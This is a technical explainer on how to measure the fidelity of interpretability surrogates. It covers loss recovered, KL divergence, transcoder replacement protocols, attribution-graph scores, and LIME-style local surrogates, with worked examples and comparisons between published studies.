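Another assumption concerns the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trained on. A small model that trains on far more text than is efficient for its size improves very slowly for much of its training. A slight increase in loss then matches a much earlier point in training, so its surrogate looks worse than an equally damaging one for a better-balanced model. Braun and colleagues raise this problem when comparing their 8% to 27% with the 10% for GPT-4. They note in their favour that they decomposed a whole model, while Gao and colleagues replaced a single layer, and replacing more of a network usually adds error. But their model is tiny and so has less ability to lose, which makes the comparison too loose to show which method is better.

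Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities. A network whose loss has risen to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute may still retain rare facts that the other model never learned, and may make mistakes on easy text that the other model would not. Converting the loss to a compute figure puts it on a more meaningful scale but adds no information about the surrogate.

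### Equal losses with different outputs

Cross-entropy loss uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose that the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the network has seen everything except the last word:

| Next word | Original | Spliced network |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Canberra | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both networks have a loss of −ln(0.05), or 3.00 nats, so splicing in the surrogate does not increase the loss at this position. However, the KL divergence is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) = 2.46 nats, and the top prediction has changed. This surrogate therefore would not help explain why the original network predicts that Sydney is the capital.

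Lower losses at some positions can also cancel higher losses at others, as in the earlier photograph example. The relation between splice cost and KL divergence shows when this happens. For a given context, let r(x) be how often token x really comes next, p(x) the original's probability for it and q(x) the spliced network's. The average splice cost is the sum of r × ln(p/q), which can be rewritten as:

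splice cost = KL(text ‖ spliced network) − KL(text ‖ original)

If the original's probabilities matched the text perfectly, the second term would be 0 and the splice cost would equal the KL divergence of the spliced network from the original. Real networks don't match the text perfectly, so the splice cost measures how much further the surrogate moves the network from the text, rather than how far the surrogate moves the network from the original. If the surrogate moves the network closer to the text, the splice cost is negative and the loss recovered exceeds 100%.

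Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that zeroing the attention part of Gemma-7B's last layer raised the loss from 2.543 to 3.082 nats, but splicing in one of their autoencoders lowered it to 2.429, a loss recovered of 121%. That autoencoder had almost no active features. An autoencoder with none outputs the same constant for every token, so this surrogate carried almost no information about the attention layer's behavior. Another, with about ten active features, scored 127%.

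They found that their text differed from Gemma's training data, and that replacing this layer's activations with their mean lowered the loss on that text. Mean ablation would therefore have been unusable as a baseline here, because it would have made the denominator of loss recovered negative. A score of 121% indicates no better fidelity than a score of 79%, because in both cases the average loss differs from the original's by the same amount.

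### Whether a surrogate should match every probability

These cases are the main reason to measure KL divergence as well, since changes at different positions can't cancel out in it. Gao and colleagues measured both KL divergence and the increase in loss when the component is replaced. Braun and colleagues trained their decomposition to keep the KL divergence from the original's output small.

Some interpretability researchers doubt that a surrogate should be faithful to this degree. If the original gives the true next token a much higher probability than the spliced network does, the surrogate has probably missed something the original learned. If the two differ only in how they divide a little probability among implausible tokens, the difference may be an accident of training, and a surrogate that reproduced it would waste some of its limited number of features on noise. On this view, it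 is an advantage that loss is unaffected by most changes in the probabilities of other tokens.

The objection is weaker against forward KL, which usually gives little weight to changes among tokens to which the original assigns low probability. Forward KL gives a lot of weight to a case like Sydney and Melbourne, which is clearly more than noise but which loss does not detect at all. KL is therefore the better measure of what the original does, including its mistakes, though loss is enough if the spliced network only needs to keep predicting text well.

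The objection suggests that work on a surrogate can stop once its KL divergence is about as low as the noise floor, which is the disagreement between equivalent copies of the original. Like splice cost, KL divergence has the weakness that the same number of nats can mean different amounts of damage in different networks. A strong model might lose much of its internal structure and still predict most common tokens well, so a small average divergence is less reassuring for a strong model than for a weak one.

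### How SAEBench and recent papers report fidelity

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders and applied it to more than 200 of them. The fidelity test computes loss recovered with zero ablation on 3,200 128-token passages of web text, and the software also reports KL divergence. The test leaves out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, because some autoencoders never saw them in training.

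They describe the trade-off between fidelity and sparsity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder. Their comparison with principal component analysis, a standard way to re-express data along new axes, shows why fidelity alone isn't enough. The method rebuilds the activations perfectly if it keeps every axis, but it then has about as many active components as the layer has dimensions, so the description is no simpler than the original. Among the autoencoders, the Matryoshka design recovered slightly less loss than the leaders but did best on several tests of whether single features match single concepts.

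Scores on this scale bunch together near the top. In one set of results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the average number of active features fell from 1,924 to 107, while loss recovered fell only from 0.997 to 0.979. The share not recovered is easier to interpret. It rose from 0.3% to 2.1%, so the sparsest autoencoder increased the network's loss about seven times as much as the least sparse one. But its features were easier to explain, with an interpretability score of 0.844 compared with 0.689.

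*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used SAEBench to compare five kinds of autoencoder for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Every kind except Matryoshka had a loss recovered of at least 1, the value for a perfect substitute, but the KL scores of those four show that they did not perfectly replace the real activations. The KL score is 1 minus the KL divergence of the spliced network divided by that of the zeroed network. In a comparison repeated over five training runs, it averaged about 0.96 for all four kinds tested, including Matryoshka.

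The KL score has the same baseline problem as loss recovered. If zeroing the layer produced a divergence of 10 nats, a score of 0.96 would leave 0.4 nats, far more than the 0.031 nats for the 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B described earlier. Jin and colleagues also write the divergence with the spliced network first, which is reverse KL, so even the unscaled values wouldn't be directly comparable with the forward KL that most compression studies report. The score can still show when a surrogate becomes more interpretable but less faithful to the original. When the researchers removed one safeguard from their training method, the interpretability score rose from 0.92 to 0.99, but the KL score fell from 0.96 to 0.84.

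*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* still used zero ablation in 2026, but some researchers now report raw losses instead. Delisle and Tan found a change to training that reduced the loss added by splicing in the replacement by up to 44%, with the same number of active features. On a zero-ablation scale, a 44% reduction would raise a score of 98% only to 98.9%. Few papers report pretraining compute recovered, and Braun and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper that did, by Gao and colleagues.

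If a paper reports the intact, zeroed and spliced losses, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do, readers can calculate the loss recovered and the increase in loss caused by the splice. They can also substitute another baseline, or look up the equivalent compute if they have a training curve. They can't calculate the KL divergence from these averages, so the researcher has to measure it while running the networks.

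## Replacing many layers at once

A surrogate that replaces a single layer receives that layer's real input. When surrogates replace many layers at once, each one after the first receives input that the earlier surrogates have altered, and adds its own error. Surrogates that score well individually, on loss recovered or any other measure, can therefore form a poor replacement model when combined.

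Suppose a network has two layers. On one input, layer 1 passes the value 10 to layer 2, which outputs 20. Layer 2 would also output 20 for any value from 9 to 11. The surrogate for layer 1 passes on 9 instead of 10. The surrogate for layer 2 correctly outputs 20 when it receives 10, but it never received 9 in training, and it outputs 12 when given that value.

| Layers replaced | Value passed to layer 2 | Output |
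|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| Layer 1 | 9 | 20 |
| Layer 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 9 | 12 |

Each surrogate passes its own test, because the real layer 2 tolerates a 9 and the real layer 1 never produces one.

Small losses also add up without such interaction. If each of 17 surrogates preserved the top prediction on 96% of inputs, independently of the others, all 17 together would preserve it on only about 50%. Real errors are not independent, so the actual figure could be higher or lower.

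### Three replacement protocols

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to test a set of surrogates for a language model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). In the single-layer protocol, the researcher tests each layer separately by replacing only its MLP. In the clean-input protocol, the researcher replaces all the MLPs, but each surrogate receives the original network's activations at that point. In the error-propagating protocol, the researcher also replaces all the MLPs, but each surrogate receives the altered network's activations.

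With both layers replaced in the example above, the clean-input protocol gives 20 and the error-propagating protocol gives 12. The clean-input protocol needs the original's activations for every input, so only the error-propagating protocol tests a replacement model that could run without the original. Surrogates that reproduced every layer's function exactly would get the same score under all three protocols.

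To see how far real surrogates fall short of this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained several sets of transcoders for the four perceptrons of their small language model. They trained every set to keep the KL divergence from the original's final output low, but some sets received clean inputs during training and others received inputs containing errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the loss rose, in nats, above the original's 2.71 when they replaced all four perceptrons.

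| Surrogate | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with errors passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A loss increase of 2.9 nats lowers the typical probability of the true next token from 6.7% to 0.4%. The same transcoders looked close to the original model when they were tested the way they were trained. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several layers, showed the same pattern.

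A third set of transcoders, trained one layer at a time, raised the loss by an average of 0.13 to 0.19 nats when tested one at a time, and by 0.56 to 0.99 nats when all four were in place. Four increases of 0.13 to 0.19 nats would add up to between 0.52 and 0.76, so in this four-layer network addition seems to explain most of the increase, and interaction between the layers the rest. In a deeper network, errors have more layers in which to interact.

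Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with errors passed on learn to compensate for the mistakes of earlier transcoders. In the two-layer example, a surrogate for layer 2 trained this way would only ever receive a 9. It would learn to output 20 for that input, but nothing in its training would determine its output for 10. The replacement model would give the right answer but would be an unreliable guide to what layer 2 does. This is a serious fault if the goal is to explain each layer, though it is acceptable if the goal is a network that takes less compute to run. Surrogates with this fault can still score well under the training protocol, but testing them under a different protocol can reveal it.

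The choice of training goal also changed how transcoders compared with parameter decomposition, which splits the network's weights into simple pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues first compared transcoders trained in the usual way, to rebuild each layer's output, with a decomposition trained on the network's final output. When they replaced all four perceptrons, the decomposition raised the loss less at any given level of sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by active parts per weight matrix, active parts per perceptron or total active parameters.

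The decomposition lost its lead when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. With 16 active features per layer and clean inputs, they raised the loss by about 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition. The decomposition's score still has the advantage of hardly depending on the protocol. Its training removes random subsets of pieces from random layers, which exposes it to many partly altered networks. Its pieces also add up to the original weights, so it has less freedom to learn a different function. The matched transcoders are the better choice for getting the closest output under one known protocol, but there is more reason to trust the decomposition as a description of the layers.

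### The full replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*

Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement model in which errors carry forward from layer to layer. It replaces all 17 of the network's multilayer perceptrons (the first of the 18 layers has none) and runs the original attention layers on the resulting activations. Its transcoders are cross-layer, meaning that each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the reconstructed perceptron output of that layer and all later ones.

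The largest version, with 10 million features, predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. Smaller versions matched less often, as did transcoders that each served a single layer. The largest version looks much better when measured layer by layer, with an average normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% and only 88 active features per token. Part of the gap probably comes from a mismatch like the one in the table above, since the transcoders were trained only on the original's activations but received altered inputs when the replacement model ran.

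Ameisen and colleagues used only passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% is not an agreement rate for ordinary text. For example, one passage about projectors ends with "how images are", and the next word is "projected".

### Why an error-corrected model always matches

A model that matches only half the time is a weak basis for explaining how the original handled a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study, called a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record, at every layer and token position, the difference between the perceptron's output and the transcoders' approximation of it. The local replacement model adds these differences, called error terms, back as constants. It also keeps the original's normalization factors and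 its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. All its activations and outputs then match the original's exactly.

This match is not evidence of fidelity. Suppose a perceptron outputs 10 and its transcoder outputs 3. The error term is 7, and 3 + 7 = 10. If the transcoder always output 0, the error term would be 10 and the total would still be 10.

The correction also works for only one prompt. If the perceptron outputs 4 on a second prompt and the transcoder outputs 6, adding the stored 7 gives 13 instead of 4. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which builds local replacement models for a family of open language models, claims a match only for the given input.

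A more informative test is to make the same change inside both models and compare the effects. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, much more in the size of the effects than in their direction. Surrogates with more features matched the sizes less closely, even though they reconstructed the activations more accurately.

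They also removed individual features from the original network and measured the effect on later features. Across 20 prompts, these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence computed from the local replacement model. The replacement model is therefore useful for identifying which features matter, but poor at predicting the exact effect of an intervention many layers later.

### Scoring how much passes through error terms

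The error terms' share of the computation shows how much the transcoders leave unexplained, although error terms can't support a claim that the outputs match. Ameisen and colleagues represent the computation for one prompt as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the predicted output tokens. Each edge measures how much one node contributes directly to another. To compute influence, they take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges entering each node to add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its rescaled edges.

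*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which compares four transcoder designs, gives clear definitions of the two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced:

- The replacement score is the fraction of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes only through nodes other than error terms.
- The completeness score is found separately at each node, as the fraction of its direct input that does not come from error terms. These fractions are then averaged, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

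Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so every path to the output starts at either a token or an error term. The replacement score is therefore the share of influence that starts at a token.

Suppose that an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and that the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score is a weighted average of the fraction of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms. The output has a fraction of 0.80 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a fraction of 0.75 and a weight of 0.80, so the score is (0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75)/1.80 = 0.78. Completeness is higher because it counts all of the feature's contribution to the output as explained, even though part of the feature's own input comes from an error term.

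The replacement score falls as paths get longer. If 90% of every node's input is free of error terms, completeness is 0.90 for a path of any length, but the replacement score is 0.81 after two steps and 0.66 after four. This probably explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
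| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of its average path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table.

Shorter paths are easier to read, but the original model may use more steps. When the prompt asked for Copenhagen's country, the single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version merged these steps. If the original does reinforce these features over several layers, the cross-layer graph is less faithful despite its higher score.

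Both scores also depend on how many features are active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph containing all of the original's neurons would get a replacement score of 1.0, because nothing would be left over as error. Such a graph would be far too large to read. With 10 to 100 active units, one published family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but another type did not. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the design with the worst reconstruction error came second of four on the replacement score. It had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the top design, so influence had more routes through features.

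These differences make it risky to compare scores between papers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for the small open models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores are well above the 0.61 and 0.80 in the table, but the networks, prompts and numbers of active features all differ.

Neither score covers how the network computes its attention patterns, because the local replacement model copies them from the original. Even a graph with no error terms could therefore leave out the part of the computation that a reader most wants to understand. For one multiple-choice question, the graph showed information flowing from the correct option, "B", to the answer, but not how the network had identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues believe that step depended on attention.

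### A 98.7% match on narrow prompts

Some replacement models have much higher agreement rates. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models save, update and use facts about a user across conversations. It used transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen had released for every perceptron in four Qwen-3 models, which have 28 to 40 layers. Agreement on the top token was 98.7% for the smallest and largest models (0.6 and 14 billion parameters) and 97.3% for the two in between. The mean KL divergence over the 100 highest logits was at most 0.0026 nats.

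The prompts were much narrower than those in *Circuit Tracing*. Each gave the model one of three tasks: extracting a fact, choosing what to do with a stored fact ("ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" or "NONE"), or answering a question. Each prompt ended partway through a fixed answer format, and Mao and colleagues compared only the next token. Instructions this specific can make the original model very confident, and a confident prediction is harder to change. It would help to know how often a trivial surrogate that always gave the most common answer would have matched the original.

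The sample was also small, with 50 prompts per task, or 150 per model. Agreement rates of 98.7% and 97.3% correspond to 148 and 146 matches. The 95% confidence interval for 148 out of 150 is about 95.3% to 99.6%, so the test can't show that one model's transcoders are better than another's.

Mao and colleagues don't say whether the transcoders in this test received clean inputs, whether attention was fixed, or whether error terms were added. Elsewhere in the paper, they use fixed attention and error terms to trace how features interact. Error terms would make the outputs match exactly apart from rounding, so the few mismatches suggest that the test left them out. But rounding could also explain the mismatches, because the models ran in bfloat16, where rounding alone can change a nearly tied prediction.

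Mao and colleagues found no detectable features for extracting facts or answering questions in the smallest model, and they use the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If the test left out error terms, the figure makes a gross failure at these positions unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the transcoders divide the computation into the right features, since a surrogate can produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's.

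### Replacing 32 perceptrons in an image generator

Image generators can accumulate errors across repeated runs of a network as well as across its layers. FLUX.1[schnell] turns random noise into an image by running the same network four times, feeding each result into the next run. Many of its layers handle the image and the text prompt in two separate streams, each with its own perceptron. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) replaced both perceptrons in 16 of these layers, 32 in total. They added no error terms and left attention and normalization unchanged. They also kept the original perceptrons in three more two-stream layers and in 38 layers of another design.

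They compared the final latents, the compressed representations from which the model produces its images, on 512 prompts. The average cosine similarity to the original's latents was 0.78. The images generally kept the same composition and placement of objects, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

In a separate test, Mazur and colleagues built an error-corrected version of the network, which should differ from the original only by rounding, and used it for one of the four steps. The final similarity rounded to 1.0000 when they used it for the last step but was 0.985 when they used it for the first, presumably because the next three steps magnified the rounding differences.

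When the full replacement was repeated on two other generators, the average similarity was 0.84 for FLUX.1[dev], which takes 50 steps, and 0.92 for SD3.5-medium, which takes 40. So more steps don't always mean a lower score. But SD3.5-medium's transcoders were much less sparse, with 867 to 2,986 active features per position in the image stream, compared with 82 to 605 for FLUX.1[schnell]. Its higher score may partly come from using more features, which makes the surrogate harder to interpret.

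### What has to match before the figures can be compared

| | *Circuit Tracing* | Agent memory | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons replaced | 17 | All, in 28 to 40 layers | 32, with others left in place |
| Prompts | Varied text, original correct but under 80% confident | Three narrow tasks | 512 image descriptions |
| Where compared | Next token in a passage | First token after a fixed opening | Finished image, before decoding |
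| Errors passed on | Yes | Not stated | Yes, across layers and four steps |
| Result | 50% same top token | 97.3% to 98.7% same top token | Cosine similarity of 0.78 |

The two agreement rates for language models use the same measure, but the prompts alone could account for much of the difference. If a replacement model matches the original on 99% of easy tokens and 50% of difficult ones, and 60% of the tokens in ordinary text are easy, its agreement rate is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 50% ≈ 79%. The same model would score 50% on a test that kept only the difficult tokens. To compare the two sets of transcoders, a researcher would have to run both replacement models on the same passages, score the same positions and let errors carry from one layer to the next in both. Because the original networks differ, the result would show which replacement is closer to its own original, not which transcoder design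 is better.

The image result, a cosine similarity of 0.78, can't be converted into an agreement rate, such as 78% of images matching. How good that score is depends on how similar unrelated latents are. One useful baseline would be the similarity between two images that the original generates from the same prompt but different starting noise. A score of 0.78 would be unimpressive if that baseline were 0.7, but if it were close to 0, the score would show that the replacement preserves much of what the original does with particular starting noise.

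## Choosing the region of inputs for local and global fidelity

The choice of test inputs makes replacement models hard to compare. It matters even more for a surrogate that only has to match the original network near one input, because the researcher must also decide which inputs count as near.

Global fidelity is the average agreement between the surrogate and the original over a whole population, such as every loan applicant a bank expects to see. Local fidelity is the average agreement over inputs close to one chosen input, such as applicants who differ slightly from a particular person. Both can use the same measures, including the agreement rate, squared differences and R-squared, and differ only in the distribution of inputs used for evaluation.

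### A surrogate can be good locally and bad globally, or the reverse

Suppose that a network classifies points by two features, x (from −2 to 2) and y (from −4 to 4), and labels a point positive when y is greater than x². Its decision boundary is a parabola. A researcher wants to explain its behaviour near the point (1, 1) and considers two straight-line surrogates. One is the parabola's tangent at that point, which labels a point positive when y is greater than 2x − 1. The other is a horizontal line, which labels a point positive when y is greater than 1. If the test points are spread evenly, the agreement rates are:

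| Surrogate | Within 0.2 of (1, 1) on each feature | All points |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| Horizontal line | 62.5% | 87.5% |

The tangent follows the boundary closely near (1, 1) but runs far below it on the left. The horizontal line summarizes the whole curve better but crosses it at the wrong angle near (1, 1). This line implies that x doesn't matter there, when a small change in x matters twice as much as the same change in y.

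*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, notes that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but not the reverse. This implication holds only if the surrogate matches the original everywhere. A surrogate with high average fidelity across all inputs can still match the original poorly in a particular region.

### How LIME fits a local surrogate

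LIME builds its surrogate in five steps:

1. Describe the input using features that a person can read, such as which words a text contains or which patches an image contains.
2. Create perturbed copies by removing random words or graying out random patches. For tables, LIME draws new values for the columns.
3. Run the original network on each copy and record its probability for the class of interest.
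4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the explained input and σ is the kernel width.
5. Select a few features and fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities, minimizing the weighted squared error.

With a kernel width of 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has 0.02, so the nearer copy counts about 40 times as much. The fitted coefficients are the explanation. If the word "terrible" has a coefficient of −0.4 for the class "positive review", removing it raises the surrogate's output by 0.4.

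Weighting doesn't guarantee a local fit if most copies are far away. For tabular data, LIME draws values around the average of the training data, not around the explained input. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect on a random forest that separated two crescents of points. LIME's boundaries for three inputs had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near each one. The surrogates also matched the forest less well within a small radius of their inputs than within a large one. *GLIME* (2023) describes the same problem for images.

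A narrower kernel can leave too little data to fit the surrogate. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, explained a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1, nearly all the weight fell on the explained input, and every coefficient in their example was zero. Increasing the width from 0.75, LIME's setting for tables, to 100 changed the ranking of the features. They instead draw the copies at the chosen scale and weight them equally. As the scale shrinks, the coefficients then approach the network's gradient, which is the rate at which its output changes with each feature. This doesn't help with a random forest, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere because its output is flat between jumps.

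Laugel and colleagues instead search for the nearest point where the prediction changes and sample around that point. On a credit dataset, this raised the average local fidelity score from LIME's 0.67 to 0.85, while a narrower kernel raised it only to 0.70. The resulting surrogate describes the nearest way to reverse a decision, so it may be a poor guide to how the probability varies around an input that is far from the boundary.

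LIME's surrogate also doesn't have to match the original model's output on the input it explains. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, require an exact match there, which they call anchoring. LIME sometimes had a lower average error over the neighborhood than their anchored surrogates, and they attribute this to LIME not having that constraint.

### Fitting on one distribution and testing on another

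A local surrogate is built on inputs from a fitting distribution and tested on inputs from an evaluation distribution. The two distributions can be the same, as long as the test uses fresh draws. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) points out that LIME implementations don't usually hold out any perturbed copies, so the surrogate can overfit to a small sample.

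If the evaluation distribution covers several separate regions, then:

overall error = sum over regions of (region's share of test inputs × average error in that region)

In Burger's crescent experiment, described earlier, the overall error was 0.0536, with most of the test points in the outer zone. If the shares were 50% inner, 30% middle and 20% outer, the same surrogates would have an overall error of 0.5 × 0.1094 + 0.3 × 0.0838 + 0.2 × 0.0437 = 0.0886. Both figures are correct, but they measure error over different distributions of test points.

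The inner zone near the input is harder to test when there are more features. Burger drew points from a bell-shaped distribution over two features, and 4.3% of them landed in that zone. With ten features, the same method would put about 1.5 points in a billion there, so measuring the error near the input requires sampling that region directly.

Han and colleagues prove that if simple models of a given form can't match the original on all inputs, any surrogate of that form will do badly in some neighborhood of inputs, however well it fits another. They also show that the best explanation method can depend on the test. Using a neural network that predicts life expectancy, they altered the features that each method rated least important and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME was among the best methods when they set those features to zero, but two gradient-based methods did best when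 they added random noise instead.

### Skill near the explained input

Squared error alone can make a local surrogate look better than it is. If a network's probability ranges only from 0.60 to 0.62 across a small neighborhood, a constant prediction of 0.61 is never wrong by more than 0.01, yet it gives no information about which features matter. Target-Model Skill corrects for this by measuring the reduction in error relative to a reference predictor.

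Burger's reference for the crescent experiment was a constant equal to the network's average probability over the points used for fitting. The results are averages over the 50 explained locations:

| Zone | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| Middle | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Outer | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All test points | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

On average, the surrogates' error was about three quarters lower than the constant's over the whole neighborhood, but only a quarter lower near the locations they were supposed to explain. The reduction near those locations would be the same or smaller if the surrogates were compared with a constant set to the network's average within the inner zone, because that constant would be at least as accurate there as Burger's.

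At the explained locations themselves, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. The network's probability was about 0.50 at each of them, so a typical surrogate gave about 0.31 or 0.69. Burger also tested whether the error came from fitting the surrogates to class labels, which discard the network's confidence. Fitting them to the network's probabilities instead gave almost the same inner error, 0.1093.

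### Perturbations that could not occur

A surrogate may use much of its limited capacity to match the network's behaviour on impossible inputs, which is rarely of interest. Burger measured how often adding noise to real data produces such inputs, using five numerical columns of census data: age, education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 variations by adding bell-shaped noise to every column. Of these, 72.9% were impossible, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or loss, which the dataset records as amounts of zero or more.

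That rate is close to what we'd expect for someone with no capital gain and no capital loss. Random noise makes each value negative half the time, so both stay non-negative in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the variations, and the other 75% are impossible. When the noise followed the correlations between columns, 73.2% were still impossible. Drawing whole records from the 150 most similar people in the training data produced no impossible inputs.

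The 73% figure depends on which columns are used, so it is not a general error rate for LIME. When Burger ran LIME's own sampler on age, working hours and four non-numerical columns, such as occupation, only 0.21% of the variations were impossible.

Perturbed inputs can also be unusual without being impossible. In a breast cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger added noise to each independently, 66% of the variations exceeded a threshold for unusualness that about 10% of real records would exceed. Noise that preserved the correlation reduced this to 12%. Preserving correlations can therefore make perturbations more realistic, but it does not prevent impossible values.

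Neither kind of perturbation proves that a surrogate is inaccurate. Someone testing how a network handles corrupted data may want both, but they are a fault when the surrogate should describe how the network treats real people.

### Different coefficients with the same measured fidelity

Burger then tested how much the explanation depends on sampling. The original model was a random forest, and the surrogates were LIME-style linear models for 250 people in the census data. The reference surrogates used whole records drawn from similar people. Others used the same records with some columns shuffled, which keeps each column's values but breaks the relationships between columns. Burger tested each surrogate on the 50 most similar people in held-out data.

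| Sampling method | Squared error | Change in coefficients | Most important feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records (reference) | 0.0064 | – | – |
| Whole records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.019 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.052 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.048 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.060 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampling | 0.0172 | 0.247 | 90.0% |

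Shuffling all the columns changed the most important feature for a fifth of the people but barely changed the error. Some of those feature changes are noise, since redrawing the records alone changed the most important feature for 8%. LIME's own sampling raised the error to 2.7 times the reference. It differs from the other methods in several ways, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference was responsible.

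Surrogates with different coefficients can have equal fidelity if they are tested only on inputs where two features move together. Suppose hours worked and income always rise in step among the test records. A surrogate that gives hours a coefficient of 0.3 and income 0 then has the same outputs as one that gives hours 0 and income 0.3. But their outputs would differ for someone who worked longer for the same pay, so a fidelity test can distinguish them only if it includes such people.

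Small experiments like these can show that a good neighborhood average doesn't guarantee a small error near the explained inputs, because a single counterexample is enough. They are much weaker evidence of how large or common the gap is. Burger's crescents had only two features, and all 50 locations were on the decision boundary, so results might be very different for inputs well inside a class. The census results held across ten random splits, so an unlucky split probably doesn't explain them. But every split came from the same dataset, and none of the experiments involved text, images or a large network.

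### One surrogate for each subregion

A researcher can also divide the inputs into regions and fit a simple model in each. In *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*, Loibl (2023) calls these subregional surrogate models. Together they cover every input, as a global surrogate does, but each model only has to approximate the original network within its own region.

SLIM, one such method, builds a decision tree with a linear model in each leaf. For every possible split, it fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on each side, then chooses the split with the lowest total squared error. It stops splitting when no split would improve the fit enough.

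In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023), Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues tested this on simulated data where the effect of one feature depended on two others. Raising that feature by 1 changed the outcome by −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on the region. A single linear model would give the feature a coefficient of about 4, which is wrong in all four regions. With the settings they examined most closely, the tree method SLIM always found four regions, while two other tree methods often split on the wrong feature and needed many more regions.

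Regions work less well when an effect changes gradually. In another of their simulations, trees with an average of 2.3 regions had an R-squared of 0.963 on test data, and reaching 0.991 took about 14 regions. Readers of the larger surrogate have to compare about 14 linear models. Testing each region separately also becomes difficult, because the 500 test inputs would average only about 36 per region.

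In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 kinds of surrogate for random forests. SLIM's predictions were closest to the forest's on 23 of 28 real datasets with numerical outcomes. They still recommend a single linear model where it does about as well, since one set of coefficients is easier to interpret. They also warn against relying on matching predictions alone. In simulations with linear effects, the linear model predicted the forest's outputs well but did not use the features the way the forest did. The original models in both studies were tree-based or otherwise simple, so the ranking may not hold for neural networks.

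### Matching the test to the question

The choice of region, reference predictor and perturbations should follow from what someone wants to learn. For a network that scores loan applications, reasonable choices would be:

| Question | Region to test | Reference predictor | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the network treat all applicants? | A random sample of applicants | The network's average score | None: use real records |
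| How does it treat people like this applicant? | The most similar held-out applicants | The network's average score for them | None, or resampled real records |
| What if this applicant's income or debt changed? | Incomes and debts the applicant could plausibly reach | The applicant's current score | Any possible combination, even a rare one |
| What would reverse the decision? | Both sides of the nearest decision boundary | A rule that never changes the decision | Possible inputs that the applicant could reach |

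When a simpler surrogate already exists, it can serve as a stronger reference. For example, comparing a local surrogate with a global linear model shows whether fitting locally improved fidelity.

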